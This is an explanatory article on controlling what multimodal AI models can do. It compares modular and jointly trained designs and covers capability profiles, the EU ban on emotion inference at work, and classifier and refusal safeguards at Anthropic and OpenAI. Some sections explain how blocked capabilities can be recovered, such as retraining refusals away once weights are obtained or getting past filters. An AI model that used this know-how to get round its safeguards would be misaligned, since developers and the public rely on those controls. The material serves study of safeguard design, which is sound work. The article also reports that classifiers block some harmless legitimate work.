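# Controlling what a multimodal AI model can do: separately trained modules compared with joint training

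## Two ways to build a model that handles text, images and sound

A multimodal AI model accepts, and sometimes also produces, more than one kind of data, such as text, images, audio and video. Researchers call each kind a modality. A chatbot that can answer a question about a photograph is multimodal, and so is a program that turns the recording of a meeting into minutes.

Developers build models that handle text, images and sound in two main ways. They can build a modular system by training the parts separately, for instance a language model on text and an image network on pictures, and then connecting them. Or they can use joint training, which trains one network on several modalities together from the start and produces a natively multimodal model. The choice affects performance and cost. It may also affect control over what the system can do, which matters because developers often want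 some capabilities without others. A reading aid for blind people should describe rooms and read labels aloud, for example, but its maker may not want it to identify strangers. Separate parts seem to offer this control, since a developer can leave out the ones that provide unwanted capabilities. People disagree about how reliably this works and how much performance a modular design gives up.

### From a photograph to an answer

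Suppose someone photographs a market stall and asks, "How much are the pears?" The price is on a small card in the picture.

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, usually a word or part of a word. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers taken from a table. Training gives words with related uses similar vectors. Researchers call such a vector a representation of the word, meaning that the numbers stand for the word in a form the network can compute with.

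The vectors then pass through a stack of transformer layers, often several dozen. Each layer performs two steps. In the attention step, tokens take in information from other tokens. The layer computes three further vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query q of token i with the key k of every token j that token i may draw on, and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

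a(i,j) = exp(q(i)·k(j)/√d) / Σₘ exp(q(i)·k(m)/√d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The output for token i is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The vector at "pears" can therefore include information from "How much", and from then on it records that the question is about a price. The feed-forward step passes each token's vector separately through a small network. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process.

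A network's parameters are the numbers that govern its computations. In pretraining, developers run very large amounts of text through the network, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples. Parameters that developers leave unchanged during a stage of training are called frozen.

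To measure how well training has gone, developers hold back some data and compute the model's validation loss on it. This is the average of −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats and one tenth gives 2.30, so lower is better. Validation loss is convenient for comparing two designs, but a lower loss does not guarantee that the model will answer a particular question correctly.

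The photograph has to enter the system another way, because the table has no entries for pixels. An encoder is a network that turns an image or a sound into a list of vectors. In the system described in *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (NVIDIA, 2026), the vision encoder divides a picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, so a photograph of 512 by 512 pixels, the smallest it handles, yields 32 × 32 = 1,024 squares. A merging step then combines every four vectors into one, which leaves 256. A connector, which is a small trained network, converts these from the encoder's format into vectors that the language model can accept alongside words.

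The language model at the centre of such a system is called the backbone. It receives one sequence containing 256 vectors from the photograph and about six from the question. If training has gone well, the last tokens of the question draw on the few image vectors that cover the card, and the model writes the price. If the customer had asked aloud, an audio encoder would have produced about 12.5 vectors per second of speech, or about 25 for a two-second question.

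### Four degrees of integration

The pears example uses one of several designs, which differ in how much the modalities share. In the loosest design, complete models pass text to each other. An image model writes a caption, and a language model answers from it. A developer can freely replace either model, and anyone can read what passes between them. But the language model cannot recover details that the caption omits, such as the price if the caption is "a fruit stall on a sunny morning". In newer versions, a central model calls specialist models when it needs them, and these may return more than text. *Breaking the Language Model Monolith* (Shi, 2026) describes Visual Sketchpad, a system in which a multimodal model calls object detectors and depth estimators and gets back a marked-up picture to work from.

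Connecting separate encoders to a language model is a step closer to joint training. The image encoder passes on a few hundred vectors, which can carry far more of the picture than a sentence does. But it processes the photograph without taking the question into account, so it cannot devote more of its output to the card when somebody asks about prices. A builder can still leave out a part, such as the audio encoder, so that the system takes only text and images.

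A developer can go further and put everything into one network while reserving some parameters for each modality. Shi's example is LLaMaFusion, which starts from Meta's language model Llama-3. Text tokens go through the original Llama-3 parameters, which stay frozen. Image tokens have their own parameters for the feed-forward layers and for computing queries, keys and values. Attention runs over both kinds of token together, so text and images exchange information.

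In the most fully joint design, a single network handles text, images and sound. The developer converts images and sounds into tokens of the same form as text tokens, and every token passes through the same parameters in every layer. No part of the network handles only images, so the developer can't remove its ability to process them by detaching a module. To produce a model without a particular capability, the developer has to leave material out of the training data (data filtering) or change the parameters after training (unlearning).

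Papers often sort these designs into early and late fusion, but both terms are ambiguous. Early fusion can mean that the modalities mix from the first layer or from the first training step. Late fusion can mean that they mix only after separate encoders or only after pretraining on text alone. LLaMaFusion mixes text and images inside the network's layers but starts from a finished language model, so either label could reasonably apply. How much of the network the modalities share and when training begins to mix them are separate choices that need separate arguments.

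Both methods are in use in 2026. NVIDIA built Nemotron 3 Nano Omni from three existing parts: a 30-billion-parameter language model, a vision encoder called C-RADIOv4-H and an audio encoder from the speech recogniser Parakeet. The later stages of fine-tuning adjust all three together. (NVIDIA says the model supports audio "natively", which shows how loosely developers use the word.) Reka used the other method for Rho-1, a 19-billion-parameter model that it trained from scratch and released as a research preview on 5 October. The announcement, *Rho-1* (2026), describes a single neural network that understands and generates text, images and video, and also takes actions. However, Reka's diagram of the model has two streams of layers, one for text and finished images and one for the image or clip being generated, with attention shared between them. This suggests that Rho-1 keeps some parameters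 separate for each job.

### The argument for separate parts

The case for controlling AI by building it out of parts goes back to *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler proposed that very capable AI could take the form of many services, each built for a bounded task, rather than a single agent with goals of its own, and that this would give developers places to apply control.

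Drexler accepts that the inside of a trained network may stay unintelligible, but he argues that a developer can still know the limits of what a component contains by controlling what goes into it. Information missing from a system's inputs, both in training and in use, will also be missing from its outputs. He concedes that a system can infer some things that nobody gave it, but only up to a point. For example, no system could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that includes no language.

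The limit also applies to chains of components, because a component cannot pass on information it lacks, whatever code the components use to communicate. Drexler makes a similar claim about skills. If training penalises a component for the computation it uses, abilities that its task does not need will tend to disappear, and he expects abilities far from the task, such as theorem proving in a vision system, to be "reliably absent". He adds that a system trained with access to an efficient outside tool will not develop the tool's ability itself, provided the training penalises the duplication. Any use of that ability then involves a part that developers can identify. Developers can also test vision or language components separately and reuse the ones that work.

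This argument works well for narrow components but less well for the backbone of a multimodal model. Drexler published a month before OpenAI released GPT-2, and the general-purpose language models that followed are trained on an enormous and varied body of text. That text already contains much of the information a builder might later want to withhold, so the condition the argument rests on does not hold for these models. It holds better for an encoder trained only on speech. Drexler did not claim that any of his measures would be sufficient, and he warned that some combinations of well-understood components could behave in unexpected ways.

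Recent work on modular language models uses a similar design to address more everyday problems. Shi argues that "monolithic" models, which hold everything in one set of parameters, go out of date, memorise private and copyrighted text, and give data owners no way to withdraw their data. The work was partly motivated by a test of eight unlearning algorithms, almost all of which left statistical traces showing that the model had trained on the deleted text. Shi concludes that developers should build in the separation from the start.

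Microsoft's *Toward modular models* describes a related scheme, in which different groups train expert models independently and a routing mechanism chooses among them for each query. If one expert was trained on personal or copyrighted data, its maintainers could remove or retrain it without changing the others, though Microsoft says this possible benefit needs substantial further research. The researchers also reviewed 29 such methods and found that some require contributors to share their training data, which removes some of the advantages.

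They end by suggesting that future work might look for a minimal dataset for training "empty foundation models" and move most capabilities into plug-in modules. This bears directly on the problem with Drexler's argument, because nobody would need an empty backbone if deleting a module from a full one reliably removed the capability.

### The argument for joint training

Reka objects to using separate parts because of the handoffs between them. In the pipelines the company has in mind, a central model plans the work and delegates it to specialists for each modality. Each handoff adds delay, and each specialist receives a narrow request instead of the whole context. Reka argues that a single network avoids these handoffs and lets training optimise the whole system end to end.

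In the pears example, if the model gives the wrong price, end-to-end optimisation can adjust every parameter that contributed to the mistake, including those that processed the pixels. But if the encoder is frozen and its vectors have lost the digits on the card, further training of the backbone cannot recover them.

Advocates of joint training also make the stronger claim that shared parameters learn relations between modalities that separately trained parts miss. A dog's bark, a picture of the dog and the word "bark" all have a common source, the dog. A network that has to predict all three with the same parameters can save capacity by representing the dog once. Separately trained networks each form their own representation, and a connector later has to match these using only the information each network retained.

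The complaint about handoffs applies mainly to complete models that pass requests to each other, so it does not settle the choice between separately trained modules and joint training. NVIDIA makes much the same complaint about "fragmented multimodal stacks" when it promotes Nemotron, which has separate encoders. End-to-end optimisation is not exclusive to joint training either, since NVIDIA adjusts the encoders and backbone together in later fine-tuning. The remaining claim specific to joint training is that its representations form together from the start.

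That is an empirical claim, and a demonstration of one model cannot establish it. In a session that Reka recorded, Rho-1 draws a lighthouse, puts a box around it, animates the picture as a drone shot, remakes the clip as a snowstorm and then describes the difference between the two clips. Reka says no second model or outside tool was used. The session is decent evidence that one network can do all of this in a single conversation, but it doesn't show how separately trained parts would have done with the same data and computing power. Sharing parameters can also do harm. Shi found that fine-tuning Llama-3 on images without reserved parameters could weaken its performance on text.

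### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of modular systems tend to conflate three claims: that a builder can leave out parts, that leaving out a part removes a capability, and that training parts separately reduces performance.

When separate encoders feed a language model, a builder can leave some of them out. The predecessor of Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, for example, took text, images and video but not audio. Leaving out an encoder closes an input channel, but it does not necessarily remove the related capability. Without the vision encoder, the system cannot take in the photograph of the stall, but the language model keeps whatever it learned from text about fruit and prices, and it will answer the question if another program supplies a good enough caption.

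Many capabilities that a builder might want to withhold do not correspond to a modality. The maker of the reading aid wants the model to accept images but not to identify strangers, and both abilities depend on the same encoder. Removing the encoder would prevent identification but also break the reading aid. The builder needs to know where in the system the unwanted capability resides, which a diagram of the parts does not show.

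How much performance is lost by training modules separately has to be measured, and there is no reason to expect the loss to be the same for every task. It could be negligible for reading a price card and considerable for working out which of several people in a video is speaking. The size of the loss also doesn't determine whether removing a module removes the ability it provided. Separate training might barely reduce performance and still give a builder little control, because the backbone can do most of what the missing module did. It might also give a builder a great deal of control but reduce performance substantially.

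Even if joint training performs better, a developer who chooses it may still be able to withhold capabilities. Drexler's premise is about what goes into training, regardless of how many parts the system has. A developer who filters the data for a single shared network can therefore rely on the same premise, provided the filter catches enough of the material and the network cannot infer the rest.

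## Deciding which capabilities to include and how firmly to withhold the rest

Anyone who wants to withhold some capabilities from a system has to write down which to include, preferably before choosing between separate modules and joint training. A capability profile lists the capabilities that a given version of a system should have, with the rest withheld. One product may need several profiles, such as one for the public and another for customers whose identity the developer has checked.

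A voice assistant for the workplace, for example, might have to transcribe what employees say and answer their questions aloud. It must not identify speakers, infer emotion from the voice or copy anyone's voice. Some customers might also want to run it on their own servers so that recordings of meetings stay in the building. Those customers would have a copy of the model's weights (its parameters) and could alter them.

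### Modalities, skills and knowledge

A profile can include different kinds of entries. Audio input is a modality, recognising a speaker is a skill within that modality, and virology is knowledge, which any modality can convey.

A builder who draws a boundary at one of these levels can easily miss a requirement stated at another. The assistant needs an audio encoder to transcribe speech, so its profile must include audio input. But recorded speech also contains pitch, accent and rhythm, which help to distinguish one speaker from another and hint at their mood. Much of this information is of little use for transcription, but an encoder trained only to transcribe may still retain some of it, and the rest of the system can use whatever remains. As with the reading aid, the builder cannot solve this by detaching the encoder.

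The mismatch is reversed for virology, which a user can bring up by typing a question, photographing a textbook page or playing a recorded lecture. The model turns all of these into vectors in the same backbone, so removing the image and audio encoders would leave its knowledge of virology in place.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company's general-access model, describes several kinds of limits. The model outputs only text, so it cannot itself speak in a copied voice. Anthropic lets it search for security flaws in source code but blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to lack the source. Anthropic also blocks help with developing biological weapons. Only the lack of speech output corresponds to a part that Anthropic could have included or left out.

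Entries also need more precise wording than "must not identify speakers". If someone opens a meeting with "Priya here, from accounts", the transcript should include her name. The minutes may also need to mark where one speaker stops and another starts, which involves comparing voices within the recording. A workable requirement would forbid the assistant from linking the sound of a voice to a name, or to a voice in another recording. A requirement against copying voices could limit the assistant to speaking in voices the builder supplied, whatever a user plays to it.

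### Starting from what the task needs

Saltzer and Schroeder gave a widely used rule for such decisions in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a paper on controlling access to data in shared computers. Under their principle of least privilege, every program and every user should work with only the privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from accidents and errors. They also recommended that the system refuse any access that has not been explicitly permitted.

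The assistant's builder should start with the tasks and ask what each one needs. Transcription needs audio input and text output. Answering aloud needs one synthetic voice. Neither task needs a database of employees' voices, so the builder should not connect one.

The alternative is to start with a very capable model and list what to remove, but such lists tend to be incomplete. For example, the assistant's three prohibitions do not cover guessing a speaker's race from their voice. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give a system that claims to do this as an example of a banned practice.

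The principle of least privilege applies only partly to AI models. Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about permissions that a computer system could grant or refuse individually. A builder can likewise allow or withhold each of a model's inputs, outputs, tools and databases. But a model acquires its skills together during training, and nobody has a complete list of them.

### What EU law says about emotion at work

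The prohibition on inferring emotion comes from Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act. It bans placing on the market, putting into service for that purpose, or using AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, unless the system is intended for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that lawmakers amended other parts of Article 5 in July 2026 but left this wording unchanged.

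The Commission's Guidelines explain how it interprets the ban, but they are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*. The Commission interprets "emotions" broadly to include intentions, and a developer cannot avoid the ban by calling anger an "attitude". Pain and fatigue are not covered because they are physical states. The assistant may detect a raised voice but may not infer from it that the speaker is angry.

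The Commission also limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, which include a person's voice, face and way of typing but not the content of written text. On this reading, the assistant may not infer from the sound of an employee's voice that she is angry, but it may infer it from the transcript. Here a boundary between modalities does match the requirement, since a backbone that receives only text can make only the permitted kind of inference. However, Article 5(1)(f) itself does not mention biometric data, so a builder who uses this distinction is relying on the Commission's guidance.

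"Workplace" is also defined broadly, covering contractors, volunteers and job applicants, as well as virtual workspaces. This article prohibits a call centre from using voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but not its customers' anger. Software that monitors the emotional tone of a team's video calls is illegal even if its purpose is to prevent conflict. An employee may use emotion recognition for personal training, as long as the results do not reach human resources or affect the employment relationship.

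In education, the ban covers both admissions and teaching at institutions of every level. A language-learning app that infers emotion is lawful for someone studying independently, but a school may not require its students to use it.

The Commission reads the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. The medical exception covers helping an employee with autism, but not monitoring staff for burnout or depression, and therapeutic uses must involve certified medical devices. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft does not qualify. An employer may measure the stress of someone operating dangerous machinery, but may not use the data to judge their performance. Emotion recognition outside work and education is generally lawful, but the Act classifies it as high-risk and imposes further duties.

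### Absent, disconnected or blocked

After deciding which capabilities to withhold, the builder has to decide how firmly to withhold them. A withheld capability is *absent* if the model never learned it or the builder has deleted it. It is *disconnected* if the weights contain it but no input or output path connects to it. It is *blocked* if the system could use it but the model refuses, or a filter stops the request or the answer.

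Voice copying can illustrate the difference between absent, disconnected and blocked abilities. If the assistant's speech synthesiser was trained on one actor's recordings and has no way to take in another voice, the ability is probably absent. If the synthesiser can imitate any sample but the builder has permanently connected it to one sample, the ability is disconnected. If users can submit samples but the assistant declines to imitate them, the ability is blocked.

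How well each form of withholding holds up depends on what users can reach.

| The capability is | When users have only an interface | When users have the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No prompt can bring it out, though users may supply missing information or use another tool | Users have to train it in, which takes data, expertise and computing power |
| Disconnected | It stays out of reach unless another path carries the same information | Users can attach their own encoder, decoder or classifier |
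| Blocked | It stays out of reach until someone finds a request that gets past the refusals and filters | Users can run the model without the filter and train it not to refuse |

Absence is the strongest of these but the hardest to establish. Unlearning may suppress a capability without deleting it, in which case a little further training could bring it back. Some researchers try to make deletion more dependable with removable modules, each a set of parameters trained to hold one capability.

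Developers can block a capability by combining a filter outside the model with refusals trained into its weights, and the effects of the two can differ greatly. According to OpenAI figures reported in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of a set of requests for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI also offers Sol without the surrounding filters to approved defenders in its Daybreak programme. That version responded to 2%, because the model itself still refused nearly all the requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, responded to 95%.

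OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* says the training also aimed to improve performance on certain tasks. The figures count responses whether or not they would have worked. Even so, the figures show how completely further training can remove refusals. An outsider with the weights could try the same kind of training, though probably with less data and computing power than OpenAI.

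This matters for customers who run the assistant on their own servers. If the builder only blocks emotion inference, a manager using the chat window may be unable to get around the block, but the company's engineers could remove it. A pipeline that gives the backbone only a transcript, as OpenAI's first voice mode did, disconnects the backbone from tone of voice, but the engineers would still have the audio encoder and could train an emotion classifier on its vectors. The builder should aim for the capability to be absent from the self-hosted version, while blocking may be adequate in a version that runs only on the builder's servers.

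Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act does not specify how firmly a developer must withhold emotion inference. A footnote in the Commission's Guidelines suggests that the prohibition may apply to placing a system on the market if the technology is capable of inferring emotions. If regulators take that view, the model's refusal to do so would be a weak defence.

The EU chose a more explicit test for two new bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados. A provider whose system is not intended for such material breaks the law only if the output is both reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

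The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists data cleaning, refusal training and content filtering among the possible safeguards. It says providers may continue to develop the underlying technical capability, so blocking can be sufficient. It also says that when someone gets around the safeguards, the provider's response should consider how it released the system, for instance as open source. These rules do not govern emotion inference, so the assistant's builder cannot assume that regulators would apply the same test there.

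### Current practice at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies block dangerous capabilities in models that have them. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. The two have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Axios reported in June that their predecessors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also shared one model (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

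Anthropic screens Fable 5.1's cybersecurity traffic in two stages. A probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activations, checks every conversation and sends any that appear to concern cybersecurity to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the exchange. When an exchange is blocked, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces.

The capability remains in the weights. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, although Anthropic ran the test without some of the browser's usual defences. With safeguards on, Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Anthropic considers its safeguards extremely difficult but not impossible to bypass.

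OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The public version will review code and fix flaws but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company combines trained refusals with classifiers and later review of suspicious use. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does not rely on refusals alone because some requests, 8.5% in these tests, still get past them. It also applies stricter refusal rules to accounts it considers higher-risk.

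Each company makes exceptions for people it has checked. Anthropic relaxes the biology safeguards on Mythos 5.1 for verified life scientists and plans a similar arrangement for cybersecurity. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported at launch that only certain American organisations could use Mythos. The Next Web reported that OpenAI is giving Astra's advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers before expanding access through Daybreak, whose members must verify their identity and accept monitoring and restrictions on use.

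All of these arrangements depend on the companies keeping the weights to themselves. Anyone who obtained Fable 5.1's weights would also have Mythos 5.1's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training.

### What legitimate users lose

Blocking inconveniences legitimate users. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's classifiers will still block some harmless work. They interrupt defensive coding less often than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but more often than those of Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI warns that Astra's checks may pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

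Leaving a capability out of a model avoids false alarms, but everyone loses it, including people with a good reason to use it. If Anthropic had kept all knowledge of software exploitation out of the weights, it could not have offered that knowledge to vetted defenders without training another model. This is probably one reason developers favour blocking, which lets them give different users different capabilities from one set of weights.

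A narrow product can sometimes reduce the conflict. Claude Security, which Anthropic offers to all its enterprise customers, uses Mythos 5.1 to scan code for flaws and suggest fixes for a person to review. Customers benefit from the stronger model for a specific job without direct access to it, which roughly follows the principle of least privilege.

The assistant's builder faces similar choices. Removing emotion inference entirely would also rule out lawful uses, such as helping an employee with autism understand colleagues. The builder could offer a separate version for that purpose, with its own profile. Removing the acoustic cues to emotion might also make transcription worse. In English, intonation may be the only audible difference between "You've sent it?" and "You've sent it.", so if the encoder discarded intonation, the assistant could not tell from the audio alone which one the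 speaker meant.

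## Joining separately trained parts

The builder of the workplace assistant can get a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech synthesiser ready-made. Methods of joining them differ in which parameters the builder trains and what information can pass from one part to the next.

### From written messages to trained connectors

The simplest method requires no further training. In *Socratic Models* (2022), Zeng and colleagues at Google connected existing models through written prompts, passing only text between them. To answer questions about video from a head-mounted camera, an image model picked the names of places and objects that best matched the frames, and a language model reasoned from those names.

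In 2021, Tsimpoukelli and colleagues at DeepMind built Frozen, a system that passes images to a language model as vectors instead of words. They kept a seven-billion-parameter language model frozen and trained an image encoder to turn each picture into two vectors, which they placed before the text as if they were words. The language model then predicted the picture's caption, and the training algorithm traced the error back through the frozen model to adjust only the encoder, which learned to produce vectors that helped the model predict captions.

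In BLIP-2 (2023), Li and colleagues at Salesforce froze both the image encoder and the language model and trained only a connector between them. The connector has 32 learned queries, which collect information from the encoder's output through attention and produce one vector each. With one of the encoders, this reduced each picture from 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers to 32 vectors of 768, about a tenth as many numbers. The researchers first trained the connector to match pictures with captions, then attached the language model and trained the connector to produce vectors the model could use.

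Flamingo, which Alayrac and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, also kept the image encoder and language model frozen, but it brought the picture in at many points. The researchers inserted new cross-attention layers between the language model's existing layers. In cross-attention, the queries come from the text tokens and the keys and values come from the picture. Each new layer changes a text vector y as follows:

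y′ = y + tanh(α) · CrossAttention(y, picture)

The number α starts at zero, so at first the system computes exactly what the original language model would. Training then moves α away from zero, and the picture begins to affect the output. Because the original parameters never change, a developer can recover the original language model by deleting the added layers.

Detaching the image encoder from LLaVA (2023) does not restore the original language model, because the language model itself was trained to interpret image vectors. Liu and colleagues connected the two parts with a single matrix that converts image vectors into the language model's format. They first trained only this matrix, on about 595,000 pictures with captions. They then trained the matrix and the language model together on about 158,000 examples of questions and instructions about pictures, while keeping the image encoder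 frozen.

### How NVIDIA joined the parts of Nemotron 3 Nano Omni

NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano Omni (2026) using most of these steps in sequence. NVIDIA built it around an existing text model to preserve that model's language ability and to make training cheaper and more stable. Fine-tuning had seven stages and used about 467 billion tokens in total.

| Stage | What NVIDIA trained | What stayed frozen | Main training material | Tokens |
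|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Vision connector | Everything else | Captions, documents, questions about images | 15.5 billion |
| 1 | Vision encoder, vision connector, backbone | Audio parts | Wide range of image and video tasks, some text | 214.8 billion |
| 2 | Audio connector | Everything else | Speech transcription | 11.4 billion |
| 3 | Audio encoder and connector | Backbone and vision parts | Speech, other sounds, music | 100.5 billion |
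| 4 | Everything | Nothing | All modalities | 57.3 billion |
| 5 | Everything | Nothing | Longer video and audio, reasoning | 33.5 billion |
| 6 | Everything except the audio parts | Audio encoder and connector | Very long documents and text | 34.0 billion |

NVIDIA trains each new connector alone, in its own stage, before training the parts on either side. An untrained connector produces meaningless vectors, and adjusting a good encoder or backbone to suit them could damage it. NVIDIA also makes much smaller adjustments once everything is trainable. The learning rate, which scales each change to the parameters, is a hundred times lower at the start of Stage 4 than in the connector stages.

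After the seven stages, NVIDIA uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. In the text-only rounds, it trains only the language model and freezes the table that turns text tokens into vectors. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni*, this limits drift between the multimodal stages. By this point the parts depend on each other's formats, so changing one can make another work less well.

Stage 3 matters most to somebody who wants to limit what a model can hear, because it trains the audio encoder on more than transcription. The encoder came from a speech recogniser, but transcription made up only 23% of the tokens in this stage. Music accounted for 43%, other sounds for 24%, and questions and captions about speech for 10%.

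Some of the supervision also came from other companies' models. NVIDIA used Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni to produce captions, and The Decoder's *Nvidia reveals what really goes into a modern multimodal model* lists Qwen's Omni-Captioner among the sources of audio data. If a caption describes a speaker as sounding annoyed, training on it teaches the model to detect annoyance in speech, so the assistant's builder would have to check the captions as well as the recordings.

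Unfreezing the backbone improved its performance on some text tests and worsened it on others. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni scores lower than the original language model on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition (82.1, down from 89.1) and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test (63.2, down from 68.3). It scores higher on AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents (41.0, up from 35.9). The later training included text as well as pictures and sound, so these changes do not isolate the effect of adding modalities. Still, a builder who had checked the original backbone against a capability profile would have to check it again.

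### How much a later part can know

Drexler's argument that a component cannot pass on information it lacks has an exact form in information theory. Let X be a recording, Y an attribute of it, such as who is speaking, and Z whatever the first part of the system passes on. The uncertainty about Y is its entropy, H(Y) = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. Picking out one of 500 equally likely employees takes log₂ 500, or about nine bits. The mutual information I(Y;Z) is the amount by which knowing Z reduces this uncertainty on average:

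I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

If the first part computes Z from X alone, then I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X). This is the data processing inequality. The proof expands the information that X and Z jointly provide about Y in two ways:

I(Y;X,Z) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;Z|X) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;X|Z)

Anyone who already has X learns nothing more about Y from Z, so I(Y;Z|X) is zero. Mutual information is never negative, so I(Y;X) is at least as large as I(Y;Z). By the same reasoning, if the backbone computes its answer W from Z, then I(Y;W) ≤ I(Y;Z).

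The best argument for separate parts is that the backbone cannot use information it never receives, however capable it is. If Z carries no information about the speaker, and the backbone receives nothing else from the recording, training or prompting the backbone will not enable it to identify the speaker from the recording.

In practice, Z usually carries some information, so the inequality gives only an upper limit, which the builder has to measure. The limit is also an average. If one transcript in a hundred contains the speaker's name and the rest reveal nothing, the average among 500 employees is only about 0.09 bits, but the system can still fully identify the people who gave their names.

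Other sources of information can break the guarantee even when Z reveals nothing by itself. If the backbone also has information S, its total information about Y is I(Y;S) + I(Y;Z|S), and the second term can be larger than I(Y;Z). For example, a label showing that Speaker 2 opened the meeting identifies no one by itself, but it identifies Priya if the backbone also has an agenda listing her as the person who will open the meeting. A builder who relies on the boundary therefore has to consider every document and tool the backbone can use.

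The inequality also concerns only what the backbone can learn about a particular input, not knowledge it acquired in training, such as virology.

### Building the assistant as a pipeline

The assistant's builder could keep the three ready-made parts separate. The recogniser turns speech into text, the language model writes an answer to that text, and the synthesiser reads the answer aloud in one actor's voice. The builder does not have to train anything, and the parts pass only text to one another.

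People speak about 150 words a minute, which is 2.5 words or roughly 15 characters a second, including spaces. At 8 bits per character, that takes up 120 bits, but the information content is lower because English is predictable. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit per letter, which gives around 15 bits a second. That is too little for a recognisable recording of a voice. But naming one of 500 employees takes only nine bits, so even a one-second transcript can hold enough information to identify the speaker.

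Transcripts often contain clues to who is speaking. People introduce themselves, address each other by name and mention "my team in Leeds". They also have favourite phrases, dialect words and specialist vocabulary. If the backbone can search the minutes of old meetings, it may be able to match an unnamed speaker to a colleague who talks the same way. This would not break the assistant's requirement, which forbids linking the sound of a voice to a name, but the distinction might not matter to an employee who expected anonymity.

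The builder can decide what the recogniser includes in its text. Many recognisers add punctuation, and some mark pauses, laughter or the time of each word. Timings reveal how fast someone spoke, and "[sighs]" reveals more. The assistant may need no more information about intonation than a question mark. The recogniser can use the rise in pitch to write "You've sent it?" and pass on only the punctuated text. For meeting minutes, a separate component can compare voices within the meeting, label them Speaker 1 and Speaker 2, and then delete its measurements.

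This design also prevents voice copying, because the synthesiser receives only the text of the answer.

Some tasks suffer badly when only text passes between modules. *Unlocking Large Audio-Language Models for Interactive Language Learning* (2026) tested pipelines on finding mispronounced words in learners' speech, and the pipelines found between 3.4% and 6.8% of those words. Smaller recognisers often did better than larger ones, probably because a good recogniser writes the word the learner meant to say. The assistant does not have to teach pronunciation, so its builder can accept this loss.

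### Building the assistant with an audio encoder

Alternatively, the builder could connect an audio encoder to the backbone, as NVIDIA did, and keep the separate synthesiser. The backbone would then receive the audio as vectors instead of words.

The vectors have room for far more than a transcript. Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, has an encoder that outputs about 25 vectors a second. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, give the width of each vector as 1,280 numbers. If each number takes 16 bits, the upper limit is

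25 × 1,280 × 16 = 512,000 bits per second

This is twice the size of the recording, which takes 256,000 bits per second when sampled 16,000 times a second at 16 bits per sample. By the data processing inequality, the encoder's output cannot contain more information than the recording, so the limit is 256,000 bits per second, about 17,000 times the information in the transcript. At Nemotron's 12.5 vectors a second, vectors of this width could hold exactly that much. Either way, the vectors are large enough to hold the whole recording, so protection depends on what the encoder discards.

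Researchers test this with probes, which they train to recover an attribute from a network's vectors. In *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged each recording's vectors and trained probes to tell 20 Mandarin speakers apart, a task where guessing would be right 5% of the time. For a small version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, the probe was right 97.5% of the time at the encoder's third layer and 92.0% at its last.

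A probe's accuracy also gives a lower limit on the information present. If the 20 speakers are equally common, Fano's inequality gives

I(Y;Z) ≥ log₂ 20 − h(0.08) − 0.08 · log₂ 19 ≈ 3.6 bits

Here 0.08 is the error rate and h(0.08), about 0.40, is the entropy of an event with that probability. The encoder's output therefore retains at least 3.6 of the 4.3 bits needed to identify a speaker. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but a failed probe doesn't show that it is absent, since a better classifier might succeed.

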